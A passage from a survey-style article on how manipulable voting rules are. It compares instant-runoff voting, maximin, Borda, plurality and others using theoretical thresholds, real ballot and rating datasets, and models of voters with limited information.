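| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 0.25 (Black only) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
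| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At θ = 0.18 with five candidates, for example, coalitions almost never succeed in a large electorate under the rules in the first three rows and almost always succeed under the rest. Two rules differ in this way only when θ lies between their thresholds. In a large electorate, maximin and Borda are both nearly always manipulable at θ = 0.05 and almost never manipulable at θ = 0.6.

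With three candidates, many of the rules have the same threshold. The runoff rules come first, followed by plurality, Borda and veto, which is also their order under Impartial Anonymous Culture. The matching order is reassuring because the two models describe agreement among voters quite differently.

As the number of candidates grows, the rules differ more and their order changes. Plurality with runoff does better than maximin with up to eight candidates, equals it with nine and does worse with ten or more. Plurality is as good as maximin with three candidates, but falls behind Black's rule once there are more than six. The maximin group's threshold stays the same throughout, so it is the best of the Condorcet-consistent rules in the table when there are four or more candidates. Borda deteriorates fastest, with its threshold rising from 0.25 with three candidates to 0.73 with ten.

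### Weaknesses of the model

The Perturbed Culture has only one group of like-minded voters, who all share the same complete ranking. It therefore doesn't describe a society with two opposing camps, or one where people agree about the best candidate but not about the others. Durand defends the model's simplicity on the grounds that it has no parameters to adjust to a dataset, so if it predicts which rules are more vulnerable in real elections, it has probably captured something important about them.

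The bottom of the shared ranking is particularly artificial. With candidates A to E, the voters who share the ranking all put E last, so A receives no fewer last places on average than B, C or D. In a real election, the favourite would probably have the fewest. This distorts the results for veto, Kim–Roush and Coombs, which use only last places. Bucklin has a related problem, since B gets all the second places from the shared ranking. Durand suggests that these patterns probably explain why the model predicts the behaviour of these four rules less accurately on real ballots.

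The *Mallows model* avoids this. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that separate it from a reference ranking. If the reference is A B C and each swap halves the probability, a voter puts A last with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. As in the Perturbed Culture, the probability that the favourite is the Condorcet winner tends to 1. A preliminary analysis by Durand indicates that the manipulation rate of instant-runoff voting also tends to zero under the Mallows model with even slight concentration. The corresponding thresholds for the full list of rules would be harder to calculate, and nobody has yet derived them.

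The results also cover only rules that use rankings. They don't apply to approval voting, in which voters may support any number of candidates equally, or to rules in which voters score each candidate.

Less is known about what happens exactly at the threshold. For instant-runoff voting, the threshold is Impartial Culture, where the limiting rate is about 17% with three candidates and 50% with five. For plurality and plurality with runoff, Durand's simulations suggest limits strictly between 0 and 1 that increase with the number of candidates. The increase makes sense for plurality because, at the threshold, the voters who prefer a given rival to A outnumber A's first-place supporters about half the time, and each additional rival gives coalitions another chance to succeed. Plurality's limit with three candidates is about 59%, according to a bell-curve approximation.

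Some rules have no critical concentration. Durand's first example uses plurality when the number of voters is even and plurality with runoff when it is odd. With five candidates and θ between 0.09 and 0.23, its manipulation rate approaches 1 for even electorates and 0 for odd ones as the number of voters grows, so the rate has no single limit.

Nobody would adopt that rule, but Copeland's method can behave in the same way. With three candidates, its threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, depending on how it breaks three-way ties. With four candidates, suppose that a tied contest counts as half a victory and that A wins any tie for the highest score. If A isn't among the leaders, the tie goes to a candidate who doesn't lose to A. For θ below 1/4, a coalition for B can make A lose to C and D while B beats them both. If the number of voters is even, the coalition can also make C and D tie,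 so they have one and a half points each and B wins with two. If the number is odd, C and D can't tie, so one of them also has two points and wins the tie-break against B.

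## Manipulation rates in real ballots and ratings

The critical concentrations give a ranking of the voting rules, but they come from an artificial electorate. To test whether real preferences give the same ranking, researchers take recorded ballots or ratings, treat them as the voters' true preferences, and count the profiles in which a coalition could manipulate the result.

### Psychologists and politicians

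*Social choice observed* (Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs, 1984) used ballots from five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets* (Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith) reports that these elections had 11,000 to 15,000 ballots each and no majority cycles, and that plurality was the only one of the six rules compared that regularly disagreed with the others. Durand cites the 1984 paper among studies in which instant-runoff voting resists manipulation by coalitions better than other classical rules. Five elections in one professional body are too few to estimate a manipulation rate, and Nicolaus Tideman's 2006 analysis still had only 87 elections.

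Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used the Politbarometer, a regular survey that asks Germans to rate politicians on a numerical scale. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election and the respondents who had rated all three as its voters. The 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 gave 126,637 elections. For each of 54 rules, they calculated the share of elections in which no coalition of any size could manipulate the result. The table gives the remaining share, the coalitional manipulation rate.

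| Rule | Manipulable elections |
| --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2.0% |
| Maximin | 15.4% |
| Plurality | 22.5% |
| Black | 23.1% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% |
| Range voting, ratings stretched to the full scale | 29.7% |
| Coombs | 34.3% |
| Borda | 37.7% |
| Veto | 44.9% |
| Range voting, ratings as reported | 81.9% |

Range voting elects the candidate with the highest total rating. Its manipulation rate is highest when sincere voters leave part of the scale unused, since a voter can then gain influence by exaggerating. Any rule can be modified to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and to use the original rule otherwise. This change cuts the rate for range voting in this case from 82% to 29%, and the rate for veto from 45% to 14%. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that with three candidates it does not change the rate for instant-runoff voting.

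They repeated the calculation with American survey data and several artificial models. Across the 54 rules, the German results correlated at 0.99 with the American ones, 0.98 with those from Impartial Anonymous Culture, and only 0.57 with those from Impartial Culture. This supports the exact three-candidate results for Impartial Anonymous Culture, which rank plurality, Borda and veto in the same order as in the table. But most of these contests never took place, and three candidates are too few to test how the order changes as more enter.

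*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage 2013) had already used the American data to study eight rules, distinguishing two strategies. *Compromising* means ranking a candidate higher to help that candidate win, as the two C supporters did for B in the second eleven-voter profile under instant-runoff voting. *Burying* means ranking the likely winner lower, as the three A supporters did to B under maximin. Plurality, plurality with runoff and instant-runoff voting are immune to burying. Plurality is the most vulnerable of the eight to compromising, but Borda, Coombs, approval and range voting can be manipulated more often overall.

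### American elections and Netflix ratings

Durand built two datasets with up to 11 candidates. The first comes from FairVote, an American organisation that has collected ballots from instant-runoff elections for mayors, sheriffs, city councils and other offices. It contains 162 elections, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. Durand excluded ten others because they had too many candidates for the computations.

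The second uses about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that Netflix released for a competition. A procedure starts with the film that has the most ratings, then repeatedly adds the film that keeps the most users who have rated every film in the set. Once the set reaches the chosen size, those users become the voters and the films become the candidates. The procedure then removes these films and starts again, as long as at least 1,000 voters remain. Running it for every number of films from 3 to 11 produced 2,243 profiles.

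Neither source gives complete rankings. Voters in the FairVote elections could typically rank only three candidates, and Netflix users often gave several films the same number of stars. Durand put unranked or tied candidates in random order, repeating this 62 times for each FairVote election and 5 times for each Netflix profile. This gave 10,044 complete profiles from FairVote and 11,215 from Netflix.

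Some rules also need a sincere grade for each candidate. For the FairVote data, a candidate gets one point for every candidate the voter ranked lower and half a point for every candidate tied with them. If a voter ranks A, B and C in that order and leaves out D and E, the grades are 4, 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Under approval voting, this voter approves A, B and C, the candidates with at least half the maximum grade. A Netflix user approves every film they gave three stars or more. Other definitions of a sincere approval ballot could change the results for approval voting.

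The random completions are a serious weakness of the FairVote data. When a ballot ranks three of 11 candidates, the order of the other eight is random. Veto and Coombs depend on last places, so with five or more candidates they rely almost entirely on random data for most voters, whereas plurality uses only the recorded first choice. Repeating the completion shows how much the random order matters, but not whether real voters are indifferent among the candidates they leave out. It also doesn't reduce the sampling error from having only 162 elections, which is about four percentage points for a rate near 50%.

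Voters may also have cast the recorded ballots strategically. In the second eleven-voter profile (5 ABC, 2 BAC, 4 CBA), two C supporters can elect B under instant-runoff voting by reporting BCA. If they did so, a researcher who treated the ballots as sincere would conclude that no coalition could manipulate the profile under that rule. Since FairVote's ballots come from instant-runoff elections, this error could make instant-runoff voting, the rule that performs best, look less manipulable than it is.

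The Netflix ratings are a useful check because users weren't voting in an election. Mattei and colleagues argue that users had a reason to rate honestly because accurate ratings gave them better recommendations. The psychologists' later elections may be another good source, and *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* describes their ballots as "likely sincere".

Film ratings also have problems as evidence about voting. Mattei and colleagues point out that some films are much better than others, which creates agreement that a political contest might lack. Users also choose what to watch, and no parties or campaigns divide them. But the Netflix profiles are less one-sided than the FairVote elections. Only 5% have a candidate with a majority of first places, compared with 37% of the FairVote profiles. A result that appears in both datasets is therefore more convincing than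 one that appears in only one.

### Proving that a coalition can or cannot succeed

A computer can't test every possible set of false ballots in an election with thousands of voters. Durand uses SVVAMP (*Simulator of Various Voting Algorithms in Manipulating Populations*), a Python package. For each losing candidate c, it removes the ballots of voters who prefer c to the sincere winner and keeps the rest. It then searches for the smallest number of new ballots that would elect c. A coalition can elect c if at least that many voters prefer c to the sincere winner.

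Finding the exact number is NP-hard for several rules, including Borda, maximin and instant-runoff voting, so the program often calculates a lower and an upper bound instead. Suppose 400 voters prefer c to the winner:

| Ballots needed to elect c | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Between 350 and 380 | A coalition can elect c |
| Between 420 and 450 | No coalition can elect c |
| Between 380 and 420 | Undecided |

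A profile is manipulable if a coalition can elect at least one losing candidate, and immune if the program can rule this out for every losing candidate. The remaining profiles are undecided, so the results give a range for each rule, from the share of profiles proved manipulable to that share plus the undecided share. Benham's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until the remaining candidates include a Condorcet winner. Under this rule, for example, 3% of the FairVote profiles are manipulable and less than 1% are undecided.

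### The instant-runoff family and the other rules

Benham's rule is one of seven closely related rules with the lowest manipulation rates in both datasets. The others are instant-runoff voting, the exhaustive ballot and four Condorcet-consistent variants. The seven rules' rates differ by less than three percentage points. Coalitions can manipulate instant-runoff voting in at most about 3.7% of the FairVote profiles and 4.1% of the Netflix profiles.

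Plurality with runoff has the next lowest rate, partly because about a third of the profiles have three candidates, and with three candidates it is equivalent to instant-runoff voting. Maximin and Schulze's method have lower rates than plurality, which has a lower rate than Borda, Bucklin, veto, Kim–Roush and *majority judgment*, a rule that elects the candidate with the highest median grade.

About 41% of the FairVote profiles and 7% of the Netflix profiles have a Resistant Condorcet Winner, who is safe from manipulation under every Condorcet-consistent rule. The manipulation rate of any such rule therefore can't exceed about 59% for FairVote or 93% for Netflix. Black's rule comes close to both limits, while approval voting, range voting, Coombs and STAR exceed both. STAR ("score then automatic runoff") takes the two candidates with the highest total grades and elects the one whom more voters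 graded above the other.

A coalition could have changed the result under approval or range voting in most of the FairVote elections and nearly all the Netflix profiles. These figures depend on how the researcher translates preferences into grades, but approval voting was also far more susceptible to manipulation than instant-runoff voting in the German survey, which used a different scale and real ratings of politicians.

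### What a coalition could achieve

A rule is more predictable if coalitions can replace the winner with only one particular rival than if they can elect almost anyone. One measure of this is the share of losing candidates that some coalition could elect. For example, B wins under plurality in the first eleven-voter profile (5 BAC, 4 ACB, 2 CAB), but the six voters who rank B last could elect A by all voting for A, or C by all voting for C, so the share is 100%.

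For the instant-runoff family, the average share is at most 2% in both datasets. The gap is largest when there are many candidates. With 11 films, coalitions could elect the following number of the ten losing films on average:

| Rules | Losing films a coalition could elect |
| --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting, exhaustive ballot | about 0.3 |
| Schulze, veto, Bucklin | about 5 |
| Borda, majority judgment, plurality with runoff | about 8 |
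| Plurality, approval, range, STAR, Coombs | nearly all |

With three films, plurality with runoff is almost as resistant to manipulation as possible, but it becomes steadily more vulnerable as films are added. Its low overall manipulation rate is therefore a poor guide to elections with many first-round candidates.

Another measure of harm, the *loss of social welfare*, compares the winner's total utility with that of the best candidate. Electing the candidate with the highest total utility loses 0%, and electing the one with the lowest loses 100%. If Borda points stand for utilities, A has 15 in the eleven-voter profile, B has 10 and C has 8. The sincere plurality winner, B, loses (15 − 10)/(15 − 8), or 71%. If a coalition elects C, the loss rises to 100%.

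With sincere ballots, range voting has no loss under this definition, because it elects the candidate with the highest total grade. But if a coalition always elects the worst candidate it can, the instant-runoff family has the smallest loss, 2% or less. That assumption is pessimistic, since a coalition might instead elect a better candidate than the sincere winner, but the result does show that range voting's advantage depends heavily on sincere voting.

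Instant-runoff voting can eliminate a Condorcet winner even when everyone votes sincerely, but it rarely does so in these data. It elects another candidate or allows a coalition to manipulate in fewer than 4% of the Netflix profiles with a Condorcet winner. Maximin always elects the Condorcet winner from sincere ballots, but it does worse on this combined measure because coalitions can manipulate it more often.

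### The power of a strategic voter

Strategic voting can also give some voters more influence than others. For each losing candidate, the *power index* divides the number of sincere voters who prefer the winner to that candidate by the smallest number of strategic voters needed to elect that candidate against them. It takes the highest ratio in each profile, then averages over all profiles.

Suppose 100 voters use plurality:

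| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
| 20 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

A wins. The 75 voters in the first two rows prefer A to C, but they split their votes between A and B, so C could beat them with 41 votes. The ratio is 75/41, or about 1.8. Only 25 voters prefer C, so this manipulation isn't possible here, but the ratio measures how much weight the sincere voters lose by splitting. Under instant-runoff voting, their votes combine after the first elimination, so C would need 76 votes to beat them, a ratio of about 1.

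In the two datasets, the average is between 1.00 and 1.15 for the instant-runoff family and higher for every other rule. The highest value is 5.93, for STAR in the Netflix data, which means that a strategic voter there has roughly as much power as six sincere ones.

### How difficult the manipulations are

One way to test how difficult manipulation is in real elections is to see whether simple strategies work. In the *unison* strategy, all members of the coalition cast the same ballot. In the *trivial* strategy, each member puts the coalition's candidate first and the sincere winner last, and leaves the others in their true order. This combines compromising with burying and requires very little information. (If the ballots use grades, the member gives the coalition's candidate the highest grade and everyone else the lowest.)

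The *complexity index* is the share of manipulable profiles at which neither simple strategy works. In the FairVote data it is 0 for Borda, so one of the two strategies worked at every manipulable profile, even though Borda is NP-hard to manipulate. The index is also 0 for maximin, Bucklin, STAR, plurality, approval and range voting, among others. It could not be calculated for the Netflix data because too many profiles were undecided.

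Mattei and colleagues also found Borda easy to manipulate in practice. In each of 296,553 elections between three films, they added strategic voters one at a time until a losing film won. Each new ballot put that film first and ranked the other two from lowest to highest current score. A ballot with the losing film first and the winner last closes the gap by two points, so the number of added ballots must be at least half the gap. In 99% of the elections, the procedure needed only one more ballot than half the gap, rounded down. Most exceptions involved films in third place, where the coalition also has to avoid electing the second-place film.

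The complexity index is above 75% for the instant-runoff family, plurality with runoff, and veto, because coalitions under these rules usually have to divide their votes. At most 3.7% of the FairVote profiles are manipulable under instant-runoff voting, so a simple strategy works in fewer than 1% of all the FairVote profiles.

The trivial strategy can fail under a rule that is otherwise easy to manipulate. Under STAR, the trivial strategy never works in the FairVote data but works in 80% of the Netflix profiles. If a majority prefers the sincere winner to the coalition's candidate, the coalition must keep the sincere winner out of the runoff. It may have to do this by also giving high grades to a third candidate, which the trivial strategy doesn't do.

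### Testing the critical concentrations

The low rate for instant-runoff voting could have many causes. In the Perturbed Culture, the cause is that a Super Condorcet Winner almost always exists, meaning a candidate with more than the average number of first places in every group that includes them. Durand checked whether this also explains the real data:

| Share of profiles | Netflix | FairVote |
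| --- | --- | --- |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Immune under instant-runoff voting | 95.87% | 96.30% |

Every profile with a Super Condorcet Winner is immune, so dividing the second row by the third gives the share of immune profiles that have one. This share is 98% for Netflix and over 99% for FairVote.

Durand then used an improved version of SVVAMP to test the thresholds for the other rules on profiles with at least five candidates. Baldwin's and Copeland's methods had seemed more promising than maximin because the earlier version had proved fewer of their profiles manipulable. With the improved version, Baldwin's method was more manipulable than maximin for four or more candidates, and Copeland's method was for five or more, as the thresholds predict. The program now leaves few profiles undecided, except under Dodgson's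 rule (about 5% in both datasets) and Copeland's method (4% in the FairVote data).

Rules with the same threshold have very similar rates. Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young are within half a percentage point of each other in both datasets. So are Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny and Dodgson, apart from Dodgson's undecided profiles. Black, Slater and Copeland are within one point of each other in the Netflix data and between one and four points apart in the FairVote data.

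Earlier studies had found that maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze behave alike, so that grouping wasn't a new prediction. The results for Young, Kemeny and Dodgson are stronger evidence, because Durand added these rules to the software for this test and their definitions give little hint of which group they belong to. Viennot's rule is also informative because it has the same threshold as maximin and a similar manipulation rate in the data, even though a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner, who is always safe under maximin, isn't always safe under Viennot's rule. The threshold therefore reflects something beyond this guarantee.

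With five candidates, the thresholds predict an order from instant-runoff voting, the most resistant rule, to veto, the least resistant. The observed order is close to this in both datasets, although manipulation rates are much higher for the Netflix profiles. Durand treated differences below one percentage point as ties. The main exceptions are Coombs, which is more manipulable than predicted at every number of candidates, and Bucklin, which is more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less manipulable than predicted with more than three.

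Veto and Kim–Roush are near the bottom, as predicted, but their rates are almost identical, even though Veto's threshold at five candidates is 1 and Kim–Roush's is 0.6. With fewer candidates, both are less manipulable relative to the other rules than the model predicts. The shared ranking of the Perturbed Culture is least realistic for these four exceptions.

The Netflix profiles also confirm most of the predicted changes as candidates are added. Plurality with runoff becomes more manipulable than maximin between seven and eight candidates, slightly earlier than the predicted nine, and plurality ends up behind Black's rule. The manipulation rate for instant-runoff voting stays below 12% even with 11 films.

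This is good evidence for a model whose only input is the number of candidates. Additional tests on PrefLib, a varied public collection of preference data, support the same conclusions. But the thresholds predict only the order of the rules, not whether a given rule will be manipulable in 20% or 80% of real elections. That rate also depends on how far ahead the leading candidate is.

### Coalitions that never form

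All these rates assume that a coalition can coordinate perfectly. Its members must know roughly how everyone else will vote, agree on a candidate, and sometimes divide their ballots in exact proportions. They may disagree about whom to elect. In the first eleven-voter profile, the same six voters could elect either A or C under plurality, but four prefer A and two prefer C. Green-Armytage and colleagues mention possible refinements, such as excluding coalitions that are unstable or that other voters could easily block. They kept the simpler measure because it requires no further assumptions and allows comparison with earlier work.

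The advantage of instant-runoff voting doesn't depend on assuming elaborate coordination. If a coalition must cast identical ballots, the instant-runoff family still resists manipulation best, and the order of most other rules changes little. Veto is an exception and does better than maximin under this restriction, because its coalitions usually need to divide their votes. However, even a simple strategy may require hundreds of thousands of people to agree on a candidate.

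Durand's main reply is that manipulability matters even if nobody manipulates. His example is the French presidential election of 2002, which used plurality with runoff. Jacques Chirac received 19.9% of the votes in the first round, Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.9% and Lionel Jospin 16.2%, with the rest divided among 13 other candidates. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2%. Some polls suggested that Jospin would have beaten any opponent in the second round. If they were right, a majority preferred Jospin to Chirac and could have elected Jospin in the first round by voting for him.

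That coalition never formed, but Durand argues that the opportunity was still harmful. Voters who had sincerely supported a minor candidate could regret it and lose trust in the voting system. The result was also open to challenge, because if Chirac deserved to win, better organised opponents could have defeated him, and if Jospin did, sincere voting failed to elect him. A manipulable rule also gives an advantage to well-informed voters, and to the media and polling institutes that inform them.

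Durand therefore summarises his position as "Manipulation is good. Manipulability is bad." He doesn't regard strategic voters as cheats, and he rejects the view that a rule is better if manipulation is difficult. Suppose 25 voters use veto to choose among 26 candidates, A to Z, and all of them rank Z first, B second to last and A last. If they vote sincerely, they all veto A, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects B. To elect Z, they must spread their vetoes over the other 25 candidates, which requires 24 of them to vote insincerely. The difficulty of doing this protects nobody, because all the voters want Z to win. By the same reasoning, the high complexity index of instant-runoff voting is not an advantage in itself, and the rule's strength is that so few profiles are manipulable.

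Regret is a reasonable interpretation of the manipulation rate, but it applies to groups more than to individuals. In the French example, no single voter could have elected Jospin by voting differently. The group's regret also depends on knowing afterwards what the other voters wanted, which nobody knows for certain when voting.

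## What a voter with limited information can expect to gain

All the rates so far come from checking complete profiles for a successful false ballot. A voter deciding how to vote doesn't know the complete profile and must guess what the others will do. A wrong guess can elect someone worse than the sincere winner, and even a correct guess may bring only a small improvement. So a profile can be manipulable even though every voter in it has good reason to vote sincerely. To measure the temptation to manipulate, researchers assign probabilities to the other voters' ballots, given what the voter knows, and ask whether a false ballot benefits the voter on average.

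### The expected gain of a false ballot

Suppose a voter has the true ranking r and values each candidate x at u(x). The voter gives probability p(Q) to each possible set Q of other ballots, and F(r, Q) is the winner when the voter reports r. The expected gain from reporting r′ instead is

G(r′) = Σ p(Q) × [u(F(r′, Q)) − u(F(r, Q))]

where the sum runs over every Q.

In the earlier plurality example with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, a profile with three different first choices is manipulable if the C supporter ranks B second. But suppose this voter has no idea how the other two will vote:

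| Other two first choices | Probability | Winner if the voter chooses C | Winner if the voter chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both A | 1/9 | A | A |
| One A, one B | 2/9 | A | B |
| One A, one C | 2/9 | C | A |
| Both B | 1/9 | B | B |
| One B, one C | 2/9 | C | B |
| Both C | 1/9 | C | C |

Suppose C is worth 1 to the voter, B is worth b and A is worth 0. By lying, the voter gains b in the second row, loses 1 in the third and loses 1 − b in the fifth, so the expected gain is (4b − 4)/9. This is negative for any b below 1, even if the voter likes B almost as much as C. At b = 0.5 it is −0.22.

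A little information can change whether the voter expects to gain by lying. If the voter thinks each of the others will choose A with probability 45%, B with 45% and C with 10%, the expected gain from lying becomes 0.495b − 0.18. At b = 0.5, the voter now expects to gain about 0.07.

*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2014) cites Majumdar and Sen's 2004 proof that, under a large class of voting rules, a voter who considers all rankings equally likely for everyone else has no incentive to lie. That belief is Impartial Culture, the model behind most values of the Nitzan–Kelly index. For these rules, a positive index under Impartial Culture is therefore little evidence that voters who know only that the electorate is random can gain by lying. To gain, they need to learn something about the particular election.

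A voter may also be unsure which rule will count the ballots. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) defines three kinds of manipulability for a set of rules. Manipulation is *sure* if a lie helps the voter under every rule in the set, *safe* if it helps under at least one and harms under none, and *expected* if it helps on average, given a probability for each rule. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A B C, B C A and C B A. If the third voter reports B C A, B replaces A as the plurality winner. B wins under Borda and veto with or without the lie, so the lie is safe for a voter who doesn't know which of the three rules applies.

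### The most tempting belief

A voter's expected gain from lying depends on what they believe about the other votes, and a rule's designer can't know those beliefs. In *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, Carroll (2012) therefore measures a rule's *susceptibility* by the largest expected gain any voter could get from lying. The premise is that people will vote honestly if this gain is small enough. Part of the paper considers only beliefs in which the other voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution. That distribution can be anything, so the measure doesn't depend on a particular model of the electorate.

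Under plurality, a tempting case is a voter with the ranking C B A who expects everyone else to support A or B. C can't win, so voting for B costs nothing, and it elects B if the other voters are exactly tied and A would win the tie-break. The chance of this varies enormously with the belief. For a million other voters, the figures are roughly:

| Probability that each other voter supports A | Chance that the lie elects B |
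| --- | --- |
| Exactly 50% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Unknown, but equally likely to be anything from 49% to 53% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Exactly 51% | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

Leung and colleagues take the contrast between the last two rows from Chamberlain and Rothschild. A voter who is certain of a 51% share is certain of the winner, but one who is unsure of the share thinks a tie is possible. In the first row, the chance of a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, from 8% with a hundred other voters to 0.8% with ten thousand. Plurality's susceptibility therefore can't shrink faster than 1/√n.

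A voter can have more to gain under Borda than under plurality with the same number of voters. Suppose there are ten candidates, and everyone else ranks A and B in the top two places, with either order equally likely. A voter who ranks B first and A second can move A to last place, which improves B's score relative to A's by eight points. With ten thousand other voters, this changes the winner from A to B about 3.2% of the time, four times the plurality figure.

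Carroll estimated the susceptibility of several rules and found that some with a reputation for resisting manipulation are more susceptible than plurality. By contrast, plurality does badly on most of the rates in earlier sections. Those rates measure something different, since Carroll's measure is based on the belief most favourable to a liar, regardless of how often voters hold it. Manipulation leverage similarly depends only on a rule's worst profile.

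Carroll also derived lower limits that apply to every rule. They extend a theorem by Andrew McLennan about rules that treat voters alike and never elect a candidate when all voters prefer the same rival. If such a rule has at least three candidates and lying never benefits a voter under any belief of the independent kind, the rule must elect the favourite of a randomly chosen voter. According to Leung and colleagues, Carroll showed that a version of this theorem holds for rules without chance even if they allow tiny gains. Under similar conditions, the largest gain can't shrink faster than n^(−3/2). For a million voters, n^(−3/2) is one in a billion and 1/√n is one in a thousand, so rules far less susceptible than plurality could exist within this limit.

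Whether voters ignore a small gain depends partly on the effort needed to get it. *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules* argues that if working out a manipulation takes even a little effort, rules that give fixed points for each place are robust in large electorates. The numbers for plurality support this. If electing B instead of A were worth $1,000 to a voter, one with the most tempting belief in the table would expect to gain 80 cents by lying, and uncertainty about A's share would cut that to 2.5 cents. The argument is weaker for a committee, or for voters who can take their tactics from a newspaper instead of working them out.

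### A rule designed for imprecise beliefs

Leung and colleagues tried to make the gain much smaller by changing plurality. Under their *repeated plurality elimination*, a candidate must lead every other by about √n votes or more to win outright. Otherwise, the rule removes every candidate who trails the leader by more than this margin, recounts the first choices, and repeats. When it can remove nobody else, ordinary plurality decides the winner.

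Suppose a million people vote and the margin is 5,000. A voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A and thinks A and B are equally popular expects the gap between them to be around 1,000 votes. That is within the margin, so both survive. C drops out and the ballot then counts for B anyway, so the voter gains nothing by lying. In the last round, the voter sees the remaining candidates as equally popular, so a vote for the favourite does the most good.

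However, the same voter can be tempted to lie under a different belief. If the voter expects A to have 50.25% support and B 49.75%, the expected gap is exactly 5,000 votes, and one ballot could decide whether B stays in the count. Leung and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that beliefs are *coarse*. For example, if voters think only in whole percentages, two candidates have either equal expected support or an expected gap of at least 10,000 votes. The largest possible gain then shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Adding a tiny chance of using another rule, under which any lie hurts the voter who tells it, removes even this gain.

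Psychological research offers some support for coarse beliefs, since people often reduce probabilities to categories such as "high" and "low". Leung and colleagues also apply their method to a variant of instant-runoff voting that removes all the candidates close to last place together. They suggest that its similarity to the real rule may help explain why voters in instant-runoff elections seem to lie so little. But the real rule eliminates one candidate at a time, however narrow the gap, and their proof relies on removing the close candidates together.

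### When voters know only a poll result

Most voters have only partial information about how others will vote. *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (Veselova, 2016) uses a model by Reijngoud and Endriss in which voters see only a summary of an honest opinion poll before they vote. The summary might be the candidates' scores, their order, the winner, or the results of the head-to-head contests. A voter considers every profile that fits the summary and their own ranking. They have an incentive to lie if some false ballot gives a better result than their honest ballot in at least one of these profiles and a worse result in none.

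Veselova compares three measures:

- the share of profiles in which some voter has such an incentive
- the share in which such a voter's lie would also succeed
- the average chance of success, using the voter with the best chance in each profile and counting zero if nobody has an incentive

With full information, all three equal the Nitzan–Kelly index. The three-voter plurality example shows how they separate when voters hear only who is winning:

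| Measure | Full information | Winner only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some voter has an incentive | 36/216 = 0.167 | 60/216 = 0.278 |
| The lie also succeeds | 36/216 = 0.167 | 36/216 = 0.167 |
| Average chance of success | 36/216 = 0.167 | 40/216 = 0.185 |

The extra 24 profiles have two A supporters and a third voter who ranks A last. The third voter can't stop A from winning but doesn't know that, because they have heard only that A is ahead. Switching to their second choice can't produce a worse result, and it will defeat A if the other two voters have different first choices.

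In larger electorates the same reasoning applies to almost everyone who ranks the leader last. Veselova proved that, when voters under plurality rule know only the winner, the first measure tends to 1 as the electorate grows, while the third tends to 0. This means that in a large electorate some voter nearly always has a reason to try manipulating, but the attempt rarely changes the result. With three candidates and more than ten voters, the two measures already differ by over 0.75 when ties are broken alphabetically.

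Less information doesn't always reduce manipulability. In Veselova's calculations for three candidates and up to 15 voters under Impartial Culture, it usually increased the share of profiles with an incentive to manipulate under plurality, Borda, plurality with runoff and instant-runoff voting. Under plurality, it also didn't reduce the share of successful manipulations as long as voters knew the winner, because a lie that would work with full information was still safe to try.

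How much a voter can gain depends on what the poll leaves out. If voters learn only who beats whom head to head, nobody has an incentive to lie under plurality, veto or instant-runoff voting. Under plurality, for example, a voter who doesn't know who is winning might abandon a favourite who was about to win. Under Borda, the same information is very useful. Suppose three voters produce the majority order A, then B, then C. A's Borda score must then be 4 to 6, B's 2 to 4 and C's 0 to 2, so A wins or ties with B. Some voter must rank the candidates A B C, and by reporting A C B that voter prevents a tie without any risk of electing C. If voters compare tied results by their worst member, some voter has an incentive to lie at all 216 profiles.

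Under the veto rule, voters who know only the final winner have no incentive to lie when ties are broken alphabetically. A voter could rank the winner last, but they would then have to stop ranking their least favorite candidate last, and that candidate might win.

In a thesis on small committees, Palguta finds that even a slight loss of information can severely reduce a member's ability to manipulate, and under some procedures it rules manipulation out. This doesn't contradict Veselova's main result, though it may seem to, because her result concerns the incentive to try manipulating, not the ability to succeed. Her results on a third measure agree with Palguta's finding in most of the cases she calculated.

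### When the other voters react too

A poll reaches everyone, so a voter tempted to lie should expect others to be tempted too. Veselova and Karabekyan add this expectation to the model in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*. Their voters look for a lie that would be safe if everyone else voted sincerely, then use it only if it is still at least as good as sincerity when all the other voters with an incentive to lie also lie. A stricter version requires the lie to be at least as good as sincerity whichever subset of those voters lies.

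Here is how one lie can spoil another under plurality:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A B C |
| 2 | B C A |
| 1 | B A C |
| 2 | C A B |
| 1 | C B A |

A wins with four votes against three each for B and C. The voters know only that A is ahead. The C B A voter is tempted to switch to B, and the two B C A voters are tempted to switch to C. If only the two B C A voters switch, C wins with five votes. But if the C B A voter also switches, C drops to four and A wins the tie, so this voter's attempt to stop A has prevented their own favourite from winning.

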